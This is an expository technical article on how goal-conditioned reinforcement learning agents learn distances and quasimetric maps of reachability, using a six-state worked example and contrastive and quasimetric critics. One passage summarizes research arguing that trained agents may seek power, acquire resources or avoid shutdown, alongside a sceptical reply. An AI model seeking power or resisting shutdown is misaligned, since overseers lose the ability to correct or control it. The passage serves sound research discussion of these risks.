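# Learned temporal distances and quasimetrics as goal-independent maps of reachability

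## What a goal-independent map of reachability would be

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The standard problem has one task, and a numerical reward marks progress on it. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning instead trains one policy on a family of tasks, each of which is to reach a different target state. The agent receives the target along with its current state. Maze navigation, robot locomotion and moving objects can all be framed this way.

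An agent that can get from any place to any other may have learned something like a road atlas that lists the length of the trip from each place to every other. The atlas would be the same whatever the agent's current destination. A trained agent might have such an atlas but make little use of it, or might let it affect trips to which it is irrelevant. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some definitions, which are easiest to check in a world small enough to work out by hand.

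### A world with six states

Five states, A, B, H, C and D, lie in a row, and the agent can step either way between neighbors. From H, the hub, it can also step into a sixth state, T, a trap it cannot leave. The agent can stay where it is in any state, and every action is deterministic.

```
A <-> B <-> H <-> C <-> D
            |
            v
            T
```

A goal-conditioned agent is a policy π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. In state B, a good policy steps left for goal A and right for goal D. The goal is equally likely to be any of the six states. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention to compare goal-reaching agents.

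The usual measure of how well the agent reaches g from s is the discounted occupancy:

p(g | s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · P(s_k = g), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s_k is the state after k steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives the probability that the agent is at g if we stop it at a random step. With γ = 0.9, the probability of stopping is 10% at step 0, 9% at step 1, 8.1% at step 2, and so on, and the average stopping point is nine steps ahead. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also counts from step 0. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that this probability equals the agent's value, meaning its expected discounted reward, when the reward is for arriving at the goal.

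If g lies d steps from s, no policy can reach g before step d, so the first d terms of the sum are zero. The best policy takes a shortest path, arrives at step d and stays, so every later term has probability 1. The sum is then (1 − γ)(γ^d + γ^(d+1) + …) = γ^d. For goals one to four steps away, the best occupancy is therefore 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. Without the stay action, an agent at D with goal D could only move back and forth between D and C, and its best occupancy of D would be 1/1.9, about 0.53, instead of 1.

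Taking a logarithm turns this quantity back into a number of steps. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) defines the temporal distance as d(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g), where V* is the best achievable value. In a deterministic world, this is the length of the shortest path. Myers and colleagues use the negative natural logarithm instead, which gives 0.105 per step at γ = 0.9. They equate the result with the arrival time, which is correct up to that constant factor. The distances between the six states are below, with starting points in rows and goals in columns.

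| from \ to | A | B | H | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| T | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

This table is the reachability map of the six-state world. It is also a quasimetric, a distance that may differ between the way there and the way back. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, require that d(s, s) = 0, that no distance is negative, and that the triangle inequality holds:

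d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A detour through w is never shorter than the shortest route. The two directions differ most at the trap, where going from H to T takes one step and there is no way back. The definition allows only finite distances, so it must be extended to include infinity for the bottom row.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved that the optimal values in any goal-reaching problem, with the sign flipped, form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric comes from some such problem. An agent that only ever has to reach D needs one column of the table, and that column can be any list of numbers. The triangle inequality constrains the entries only when there are other goals: if A is two steps from H and H is two steps from D, the entry for A to D cannot exceed 4. Wang and colleagues also point out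 that the values of a suboptimal policy need not form a quasimetric. A trained network could therefore hold either the shortest distances possible in the environment or the distances a particular agent achieves.

Outside such a simple world, even "reaching" a goal is ambiguous. Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish goals that persist and give a reward on every visit, goals that count only at an exact time, and goals that the agent must reach within a window. They prove that the three can require different behavior. For example, an agent that must cross a river may do best to jump, with an 8% chance of success, or to walk round by the bridge, depending on the type of goal. In a deterministic world, persistent and windowed goals both reduce to finding the shortest path, and waiting actions make exact-time goals equivalent to undiscounted windowed goals. The six-state world is deterministic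 and has waiting actions.

### The critic and its two encoders

For a large world no table is feasible, so the agent learns a function that stands in for one. The critic scores a state, an action and a goal:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

The state encoder φ turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and the goal encoder ψ does the same for the goal. The score is the inner product of the two lists, meaning the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Eysenbach and colleagues train both encoders contrastively to distinguish a state's actual future states from randomly paired ones. The ideal score is log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)], which compares the goal's occupancy after that action with how common the goal is in the data.

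Suppose an agent in B has goal D and follows the shortest path after its first move. Stepping right gives an occupancy of 0.9³ = 0.729, staying put gives 0.656, and stepping left gives 0.590. The term p(g) is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and a policy trained to raise the score steps right.

φ does not depend on the goal. The list for "B, step right" is the same whether the goal is D, A or T, so if the critic is accurate for every goal, that list must contain enough information about B to determine where the step leads in relation to all of them. This makes a goal-independent map a natural thing to look for in these agents. The policy, however, is a separate network that takes state and goal together, with no such split built in.

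### Three claims

The loose question of whether an agent "has a map" covers three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Containment is the claim that the agent's representations contain the table, so that an outsider could use them to recover the distance from each state to each goal. In the six-state world, one would compare the recovered distances with the 36 entries above.

Readout concerns facts about a single state rather than a pair of states. For example, H is central because the distances in its row add up to 7, compared with 13 for A. H also gives the agent more control over where it ends up than T does, since every choice in T has the same result. These facts follow from the table by arithmetic, so an agent that contains the table could in principle compute them. Readout further requires that a simple procedure can extract such facts about H from the representation of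 H alone, without running through a list of goals.

To say that an agent uses the map is to claim that its behavior depends on such facts whatever its goal. Passing through H on the way from A to D is no evidence of this, because every route from A to D goes through H. Better evidence would be an agent visiting or staying at H when doing so delays reaching its goal. For example, if an agent in B with goal A visits H first, it reaches A at step 3 instead of step 1, and its occupancy of A falls from 0.9 to 0.729. An agent with goal T that lingers at H would also count.

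The reason to expect such a pull is also why the topic interests people who worry about AI. Five of the six goals call for a step toward H from A and D, and four of the six do from B and C. Training on many goals therefore rewards the same move repeatedly, and the habit might outlast a change of goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the underlying idea. It measures a state's power by the optimal value available from it, averaged over many reward functions, and proves that in environments with certain symmetries most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that since many real tasks require resources, training could consistently reinforce acquiring them until that becomes a goal in itself. *Power-seeking can be probable and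 predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the formal argument to new situations, where a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown, on the assumption that it learned a goal in training. If something similar happened in a goal-conditioned agent, changing its instructions would not remove the pull.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Similarly, being able to read a map of reachability out of an agent does not show that the agent uses it. There is further reason to doubt that goal-conditioned agents seek out hubs, because their training penalizes detours. Modirshanechi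 and colleagues prove that, for persistent goals, average performance equals a constant plus the agent's "goal sensitivity", the gain from pursuing the commanded goal over pursuing one picked at random. A policy that behaved identically under every command would have no goal sensitivity. A pull toward hubs can still survive where it adds no detour, as between two equally short routes, where training stopped short of the optimum, or in situations that training never covered, and such cases are common in practice.

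### Holding a map without following it

It is easy to build an agent that contains goal-independent information about reachability without using it. Suppose an agent has the exact table and always steps to the available state with the smallest entry in the goal's column. In B with goal D, the column's entries are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for H, so the agent steps to H. It reaches every reachable goal by a shortest path without ever using the sum of a row. If its goal is T, it enters the trap just as it would go to any other goal. Park and colleagues prove more generally that a goal's column of distances is enough to support an optimal policy.

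*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers imperfect agents. If an agent's success rate on sequences of up to n sub-goals stays within a fixed factor of the best possible, its policy alone determines an approximate model of the environment's transition probabilities, and the model gets more accurate as n grows. The method for recovering this model offers the agent either-or goals and infers from its first choice which option was more likely to succeed. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the transitions with low average error, even though the agents failed completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

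The theorem strongly supports the claim that capable agents contain a model, with two limits. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which the trap violates. Its bound is also trivial for sequences of length one, such as "reach D", so it does not cover agents that can only reach single states. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use".

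It also matters which network contains the map. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared agents whose policy and critic share a representation with agents that keep the two separate. In video-game levels, separation increased the information carried from one moment to the next by 324% in the critic's representation and reduced it by 96% in the policy's. The critic specialized in values and dynamics, and the policy in information relevant to the next action. These agents were not goal-conditioned, but contrastive agents also keep policy and critic separate, so by inference a map found in the critic may be missing from the policy.

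The most direct test is to give the map to the policy. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned description of the goal with exact shortest-path distances from up to 256 landmark states, in simulated mazes where agents learn from recorded data. Of nine comparisons, six showed no distinguishable difference, two favored the exact distances and one favored the learned description. They then corrupted the distances. On a large maze, the worst corruption partly reversed the ranking of faraway goals, but success fell by only 5 or 6 points out of 100, which was within the noise. In contrast, a richer encoding of the agent's own position raised success on the same maze from 32 to 84 with one of the two learning algorithms.

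Park and colleagues had found that learned columns of distances improve performance across 20 tasks. Sakib and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that the accuracy of the distances explains the improvement, at least in mazes. Their result concerns distances to the goal the agent is pursuing, where a map should be most useful. Since the agent gains so little from the distances there, we have no grounds for assuming that it acts on a state's centrality when its goal lies elsewhere.

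## Learning which goals are reachable with a contrastive critic

A critic can serve as the reachability map only if its scores track how reachable each goal is. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2022, learns such scores using only the order of states in recorded trajectories, without a hand-written reward or a table of distances.

### One round of training

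The agent acts under a series of commanded goals and stores its trajectories in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw from the buffer a state s and the action a that the agent took there.
2. Draw a waiting time from a geometric distribution, the same one that defines the discounted occupancy but counted from one step ahead. The state that many steps later in the same trajectory is the positive goal for (s, a).
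3. Repeat until there is a batch, typically of 256 pairs and their 256 positive goals. For any one pair, the other 255 goals serve as negatives.
4. Score every pair against every goal. The true matches lie on the diagonal of a 256-by-256 grid.
5. Adjust φ and ψ to raise the scores on the diagonal relative to the rest.
6. Draw states and goals, let the policy pick an action for each, and adjust the policy to raise the critic's score for that action and goal.

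The agent then collects more data with the new policy and repeats the cycle. With γ = 0.99, the usual setting, the average waiting time is 100 steps. Starting the count at the next step instead of the current one multiplies the occupancy of every state except the current one by 1/γ, which doesn't change any rankings.

Researchers disagree about which goals to use in step 6. Eysenbach and colleagues got the best results with random states from the buffer and poor ones with later states from the same trajectory, perhaps because those goals are too easy. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, found the opposite in their setup and recommend using only later states. The choice matters for using the critic as a map, because a policy trained only on goals from the same trajectory never practices on pairs of states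 that its data do not connect. The critic may therefore hold scores for goals that the policy has not learned to pursue.

### The optimal score

In the original version of step 5, each cell of the grid is a yes-or-no classification: either the goal really came later in that pair's trajectory, or it is a random one. The logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability of "yes". Fix one pair (s, a) and one goal g. The goal turns up as a positive with probability p(g | s, a) and as a negative with probability p(g), its share of all the later states drawn from the buffer. With positives and negatives weighted equally, training maximizes

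p(g | s, a) · log σ(f) + p(g) · log(1 − σ(f))

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(g | s, a) · (1 − σ(f)) = p(g) · σ(f). Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) = e^f, the optimal score is the log-ratio from the previous section, written as a difference:

f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

The second term can easily outweigh the first. Suppose that, after a given state and action, the recorded agents reach two goals with an occupancy of 0.05 each, but one goal makes up 1% of the later states in the buffer and the other 10%. The rare goal scores log 5 = 1.61 and the common one log 0.5 = −0.69. At γ = 0.99, 229 extra steps of travel would produce the same gap of 2.30. Hubs tend to be common because many trips pass through them, so the raw score makes them look harder to reach than they are.

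The agent's behavior does not suffer, since log p(g) is the same for every action.

### What each loss leaves undetermined

Most later agents replace the yes-or-no classification with a multiple-choice one, called InfoNCE. In the forward version, the critic has to pick the true goal of one state-action pair from all the goals in the batch. In the backward version, it has to pick the state-action pair that led to one goal from all the pairs in the batch. For the i-th pair and its goal, the two losses are

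forward: −log [ exp f(s_i, a_i, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(s_i, a_i, g_j) ]

backward: −log [ exp f(s_i, a_i, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(s_j, a_j, g_i) ]

The forward loss compares scores only within a row of the grid. Adding 5 to every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^5, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore determines the scores for each pair (s, a) only up to an added constant c(s, a), which can differ between pairs. The backward loss compares scores only within a column, so it determines the scores for each goal g only up to an added constant C(g).

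The symmetrized loss is the sum of the two. A score that minimizes both must differ from the log-ratio above by a term that depends only on (s, a) and also only on g, so that term must be a constant. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the optimal score, which holds in the limit of large batches.

These leftovers affect different measurements. Out-closeness, computed from a row of the map, is how quickly a state reaches the others on average. In-closeness, computed from a column, is how quickly the others reach that state on average.

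| Loss | Extra terms in the optimal score | Can they change the action chosen? | Can they reorder states by out-closeness? | Can they reorder states by in-closeness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −log p(g) | no | no | yes |
| Forward | −log p(g) − log c(s, a) | yes | yes | yes, through p(g) |
| Backward | −log p(g) − log C(g) | no | no | yes, through both |
| Symmetrized | −log p(g) − constant | no | no | yes, through p(g) |

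A term that depends only on the goal does not change how states rank by out-closeness, because the average for every starting state runs over the same goals. The function c(s, a) is a more serious problem because it can change which action scores highest. In state B of the six-state world, the logarithms of the best occupancies of D are −0.32 for stepping right, −0.42 for staying put and −0.53 for stepping left. If c added 0.25 to every score for "B, step left", that action would score highest for D and for all the other goals as well. The agent would then step toward A whatever goal it was given. To an observer, this would look like the goal-independent pull expected of an agent using its map, but it would come from an arbitrary number that the loss does not determine.

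Eysenbach and colleagues noticed this problem when they derived the forward variant, and they added a penalty on the squared log-sum-exp of each row (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores). The penalty pushes c(s, a) toward one common value, but the derivation involves approximations, so it may not remove all the variation in c. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call the penalty essential and apply it at ten times the original strength.

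How to correct in-closeness depends on the loss. With the binary or symmetrized loss one can, at least in a small world, count how often g appears among the sampled later states and add log p(g) back. Counting does not recover C(g). Myers and colleagues remove both terms by subtracting the goal's score with itself, which gives their successor distance. Betweenness, or how often a state lies on the shortest paths between others, needs a similar correction. To test whether w lies on the way from s to g, one adds the scores for the two legs and compares the sum with the score for the whole trip, which cancels the terms for g but leaves those for w.

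Taking measurements from a critic therefore requires knowing which loss trained it, and papers use different ones. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use the symmetrized loss by default. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the forward loss, and *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the backward loss. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the backward loss but writes the critic as the plain log-ratio, without C(g). The omission does no harm there because the agents pursue only one goal. Park, Son and colleagues train two critics. The one that guides the policy uses the backward loss. The other compares pairs of states and uses the symmetrized loss, which suits it because its scores are added up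 along a chain of waypoints, where a leftover term for each waypoint would distort the plan.

Many recent agents replace the inner product with the negative Euclidean distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g). This score can never be positive, but the log-ratio is positive for every goal that the state-action pair makes more likely than average. InfoNCE losses have a free constant that can absorb the difference. The binary loss has none, so the classifier's output σ(f) can never exceed one half, even when "yes" is the more likely answer. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared ten losses using the negative distance and found the binary one among the worst, and this mismatch may be part of the reason.

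Park, Son and colleagues instead give all representations length 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. The critic can therefore represent a goal's occupancy as at most e² ≈ 7.4 times higher from the best starting point than from the worst. At γ = 0.99, this ratio corresponds to a difference of about 200 steps. For larger differences, the critic cannot reach the optimal score that their derivation assumes.

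### Whose reachability the score describes

The term p(g | s, a) in the optimal score is the occupancy that the agents in the buffer achieved, averaged over the goals they were pursuing at the time. It can be far below the best achievable occupancy. Suppose the buffer for the six-state world holds only trajectories in which the agent walks straight to its goal and stays there, with all goals equally common. An agent that steps right from H is going to either C or D. Its occupancy of D is 0 if it is going to C and 0.81 if it is going to D, so the average is 0.405. This converts to a distance of 8.6 steps, although D is two steps away.

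The entry for stepping left from H has a larger error. No recorded agent steps left there on its way to D, so the occupancy is zero and the ideal score is minus infinity, even though an agent that stepped left could turn round and reach D at step 4. A policy trained on these scores would still correctly step right, so a policy can behave flawlessly even when the critic's distances are badly wrong.

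Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) state in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that contrastive methods recover the values of the policy that gathered the data, not the optimal values. Temporal-difference learning, which updates the score of a state partly from the critic's own score for the next state, can in theory recover the optimal values. C-learning, an earlier method that Eysenbach and colleagues reinterpret as contrastive, works this way. It estimates the occupancy of g under the policy pursuing g, which would be 0.81 in the example. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a combination of the two methods was consistently among the best. According to *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later method, TD InfoNCE, added temporal differences to the InfoNCE loss, which let agents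 join pieces of different trajectories.

When the agent keeps collecting data, part of the problem shrinks, because a better policy produces better trajectories for the next round. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, with finite sets of states and actions and a perfect critic, each round improves the policy up to an error of 2γε/(1 − γ). The proof requires discarding trajectories whose probability under the commanded goal differs by more than a fraction ε from their probability under the goal actually reached. At γ = 0.99 the error is 198ε. Since values here are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. Discarding trajectories could also hurt performance, so the main experiments omit this step, and the theorem does not strictly cover their agents.

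Even a powerful critic learns poorly from narrow data. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues separated the effects of data quality and network capacity by training three agents at once. One collected all the experience, and the other two, one with deep networks and one with shallow ones, learned only from that experience. The deep learner clearly beat the shallow one when the collector was deep and explored widely, but both did about equally badly when the collector was shallow.

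Neural networks can, however, give sensible scores to some trips missing from the buffer. If the buffer for the six-state world held trips from A to H and from H to D but none from A to D, the ideal score for A and D would again be minus infinity. A trained network might still give the pair a sensible value, because it has to represent similar states in similar ways. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this in a U-shaped maze, training a simulated four-legged robot only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart. With networks of depth 4, the robot reached only the easiest of the new goals, 4 units away. With networks of depth 64, it sometimes reached the hardest, which required crossing the 6-unit span of the maze. A critic's accuracy on untried trips therefore depends on how the network generalizes, which the formula for the optimal score does not describe.

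Episodes that end early also distort the critic's scores. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a fall or a collision ends the episode. The positive goal must come from the states before the failure, so the sampling procedure rescales a short future until its probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps left before a fall, the true total is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096, so rescaling inflates the occupancy of every goal in that stretch more than tenfold. The score of a dangerous action rises for all the goals it briefly reaches. This resembles the arbitrary function c(s, a), but the symmetrized loss would not remove it, because the error is in the sampled data. If the scores were read as a measure of centrality, states close to failure would look well connected. Li and colleagues correct the error by training a small extra network to predict how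 much of the future remains. On all twelve tasks, their agents spent at least as much time at the goal as uncorrected ones, and on nine they spent much more.

### How well contrastive agents reach their goals

In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, mazes and a four-legged walking robot. When agents saw only camera images, the contrastive agent succeeded less than half the time on two of the hardest arm tasks, pushing a puck and moving a block between bins, but none of the methods it was compared with made any progress. They also trained agents on fixed recordings of the four-legged robot in mazes. A version with five critics succeeded in 80% of attempts in the smallest maze, and in 49% and 54% on the two datasets from the largest. The strongest competitor, a temporal-difference method called IQL, scored 88%, 40% and 48% on the same datasets. These results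 showed that a method without temporal differences could compete on long routes.

Experiments were slow until Bortkiewicz and colleagues released JaxGCRL, a codebase and benchmark that runs the simulator and the training on one graphics processor. It trains an agent for 10 million steps in about 10 minutes, up to 22 times faster than the original code. Contrastive learning did best overall among the methods they compared, but even with large networks and 300 million steps, success stayed around 40% in two of the harder tasks, a large maze and one where the four-legged robot pushes a ball to a target.

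Success here means reaching the goal at least once in an episode, a lenient standard when the agent's objective rewards staying there. On seven tasks, the best agent spent less than half of the episode at the goal. The simulated humanoid threw itself at the target and fell. Bortkiewicz and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy was not optimizing its objective effectively. Another possible explanation is the inflated scores that Li and colleagues describe, since a fall ends the humanoid's episode.

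Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues then made the networks much deeper. Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time spent near the goal by 2 to 5 in manipulation tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in humanoid tasks. These multiples start from low baselines and are not success rates. The behavior also changed: at depth 4 the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the target, and at depth 16 it walked there upright. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. The deep contrastive agents beat the other methods on eight of ten tasks, while the temporal-difference methods did not improve beyond 4 layers.

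Depth alone does not solve the longest tasks. Park, Son and colleagues compared plain contrastive learning with a version that uses the learned representations to plan a variable number of waypoints between the current state and the goal. The two did about equally well at stacking two cubes, but the planning version's lead grew with the number of cubes. It succeeded at stacking five cubes with a gripper, while the five other methods tested, including plain contrastive learning, had a success rate of zero. The planner has no trained network of its own, so the representations must have contained information about the route that the plain policy did not use.

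By contrast, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found little evidence that network depth helps on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from fixed datasets and cannot gather more data. Networks with 4 layers often had the highest success rate there. Zheng and colleagues report that their quasimetric method, which uses temporal differences over many steps, outperforms earlier methods on OGBench tasks of up to 4,000 steps. This fits the theory, since an agent that cannot collect better data is limited to the reachability of the policy that produced its dataset. The critics also differ, since the standard OGBench configuration, as *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes it, pairs the binary loss with an inner product, whereas JaxGCRL agents usually pair an InfoNCE loss with a negative distance. Both approaches are called contrastive reinforcement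 learning, but evidence about the map inside one kind of agent does not necessarily apply to the other.

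## Turning reachability into a distance

A contrastive critic's score rises as a goal gets easier to reach, but flipping its sign does not give a distance, as the six-state world shows. Suppose all six states are equally common in the buffer, γ is 0.9, and the critic has learned the best achievable occupancies. Then log p(g) is −1.79 for every goal. The flipped score from H to itself is −1.79, where a distance should be 0. From A to D it is 0.42 − 1.79 = −1.37. From A to H and from H to D it is −1.58 each, which makes −3.16 in total. Splitting the trip at H therefore appears to shorten it, although every route from A to D already goes through H. Splitting at any waypoint w on the route lowers the total by −log p(w), so the rarest waypoints look like the best shortcuts.

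### The successor distance

Myers and colleagues remove the error by subtracting the goal's score with itself:

f(g, a, g) − f(s, a, g) = log p(g | g, a) − log p(g | s, a)

Both scores contain log p(g), so it cancels, along with any other term that depends only on the goal. (The forward InfoNCE loss also leaves a term that depends on the state and action, and that one survives.) They call the result the successor distance and define it for the best policy:

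d(s, g) = min over π of log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ]

One of their lemmas makes this easier to interpret. Let τ be the number of steps until the agent first arrives at g. From then on, its future is that of an agent that started at g, discounted by γ^τ. So p(g | s) = E[γ^τ] · p(g | g), where E is the average over chance, and

d(s, g) = min over π of −log E[γ^τ]

The ratio removes the effect of what happens after arrival. In the six-state world without a stay action, the best occupancy of D starting from D was 0.53. Starting from C it is 0.9 times that, so the ratio still gives a distance of one step. With the stay action, p(g | g) is 1 and the distance is −log γ^τ, or τ log(1/γ), where τ is the number of steps. Dividing by log(1/γ) recovers the 36 entries of the table.

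When a critic's training goals start one step ahead of the current state and the agent can wait in place, a state one step from the goal has occupancy 1, the same as the goal itself. The subtraction then puts neighbors at distance 0 and every other pair of different states one step too close. Adding log(1/γ) to each distance between different states corrects this.

The triangle inequality holds even when actions have random outcomes. Imagine an agent that follows the best policy for reaching w and, on arrival, switches to the best policy for g. Its travel time is at most τ₁ + τ₂, the times of the two legs. What happens after w does not depend on how the agent got there, so the average of γ^(τ₁+τ₂) is the product of the two separate averages. The best policy for g does at least as well as this two-stage plan:

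E[γ^τ(s→g)] ≥ E[γ^τ(s→w)] · E[γ^τ(w→g)]

Taking −log of both sides gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The two-stage plan requires memory of whether the agent has visited w, but for a fixed goal some policy without memory is always at least as good.

Randomness changes what the distance means. Suppose that stepping right from H lands in the trap one time in ten. The average number of steps from H to D is then infinite, because some trips never arrive. At γ = 0.9, the successor distance is −log(0.9 × 0.9²), which is equivalent to exactly three steps, two for the walk and one for the risk. At γ = 0.99, the same 10% risk adds about 10.5 steps. The distance therefore counts risk as extra steps, and γ determines how many, so changing γ can change which of two goals is nearer.

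Random transitions can also keep a state that lies on many routes off the shortest path. In one of Myers and colleagues' worked examples, state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. The distance from 1 to 4 is two steps. The distance from 1 to 2 is one step plus log 2, and log 2 equals 69 steps at γ = 0.99. The route through state 2 therefore adds up to 71 steps, even though half of all agents take it and arrive in two. A search for hubs that only checks which states lie on shortest paths would miss state 2.

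### Networks that cannot break the triangle inequality

The ideal scores yield a quasimetric, but a trained critic has errors, and nothing in an inner product prevents them from breaking the triangle inequality. Several groups therefore use networks whose output is a quasimetric whatever their weights. The most common is the metric residual network (MRN), which Liu and colleagues introduced for goal-reaching agents. In a simple version,

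d(x, y) = max_i max(0, h_i(x) − h_i(y)) + ‖k(x) − k(y)‖

The network learns two lists of numbers for each state, h and k, and the distance from x to y is the sum of two terms. The first term measures only decreases in the h coordinates from x to y, so it can differ by direction. The second is the ordinary straight-line distance between the k lists, which is the same in both directions. A coordinate's decreases along a route add up to at least its overall decrease, so each coordinate obeys the triangle inequality, and taking a maximum or a sum preserves it. The straight-line distance must not be squared, because a squared length violates the inequality, and Myers and colleagues apply a correction for this.

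Two coordinates are enough to represent a short way into the trap and a long way out. Let h be (0, 1) at H and (100, 0) at T, and let k be the same at both. The distance from H to T is 1, because the second coordinate falls by 1, and the distance back is 100, because the first falls by 100. A trained network has finite weights and can't output an infinite distance, so it can only make the way out very long.

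With enough coordinates, the first term alone can represent any finite quasimetric. Let each state x have one coordinate per goal, h_g(x) = d(x, g), so that h(x) is the row of the reachability map for x. By the triangle inequality, no coordinate falls by more than d(x, y) from x to y, and the coordinate for y falls by exactly that much. An MRN could therefore store the map row by row, but training doesn't guarantee this, since many other arrangements give the same distances.

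Interval quasimetric embeddings (IQE), which Wang and colleagues use, compute distance as a length instead of a maximum. Each coordinate that increases from x to y defines an interval on a line, and the distance is the total length these intervals cover, counting overlaps once.

Myers and colleagues learn the successor distance by writing the critic as c(g) − d((s, a), g), where d is an MRN and c is a separate network that lets the critic take positive values. They train the critic with the symmetrized contrastive loss and then discard c. They call the method contrastive metric distillation. A second version first trains an ordinary inner-product critic and then fits an MRN to its distances.

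The benefit comes from trips missing from the data. In the earlier example of a buffer with no trip from A to D, contrastive training pushes the two states apart, but the network's form keeps their distance no greater than the distance from A to H plus the distance from H to D. Myers and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional plane with four kinds of one-way trajectories, where many goals required combining parts of different trajectories. Their agent reached about 80% of goals, and the best earlier method reached about 50%. An ordinary contrastive agent in the comparison used the same features, so the gain comes from the form of the network. In the largest mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, their first version succeeded in 68% and 75% of attempts on two datasets, compared with 49% and 54% for contrastive learning, though all the networks were small.

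The distances these networks learn still don't match the definition, which assumes the best policy, because their contrastive loss reflects how the recorded agents behaved. The triangle inequality can shorten a distance by joining recorded trips, but this doesn't help where the recorded agents were slow on every leg.

### Quasimetric RL

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by never estimating what the recorded agents achieved. Their method, Quasimetric RL (QRL), trains a quasimetric network on two demands:

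maximize the average of d(s, g) over random pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every observed step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The shortest chain goes taut first, and its length is the distance between the objects.

In the six-state world, the observed steps cap d(A, B), d(B, H), d(H, C) and d(C, D) at 1. The triangle inequality then caps d(A, D) at 4, and the maximization raises it to 4. The true shortest-path distances equal all the caps and form a quasimetric, so a network can reach every cap at once. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimum is exactly the shortest-path distance if the dynamics are deterministic and the data cover the states and steps that matter. A network that can approximate any quasimetric comes close to this distance, up to a known scale. The proof does not require skilled agents, so the data can come from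 random wandering.

One test of QRL used a toy problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Dividing position and velocity into a 160 × 160 grid made it possible to compute the true distances. Using data from a random policy, QRL recovered the structure of those distances, while the contrastive critic's values mostly resembled the random policy's slow progress. In tests of reaching nine different states, QRL agents scored 85.6 out of 100. Contrastive agents scored 53.8, or 72.3 with a quasimetric network.

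No observed step leaves T, so nothing caps the distances from T, and the maximization pushes them up without limit. In practice the objective gives less weight to distances that are already large, so they end up large and somewhat arbitrary. Large distances are correct for a trap. But QRL would also assign them to a state that the agent could easily leave and was never recorded leaving, so the map would not distinguish the two. The network's generalization reduces this problem. On the hill, a planner limited to the recorded steps scored 75.9 on the nine states, below QRL's 85.6, so the network must have filled in steps that were missing from the data.

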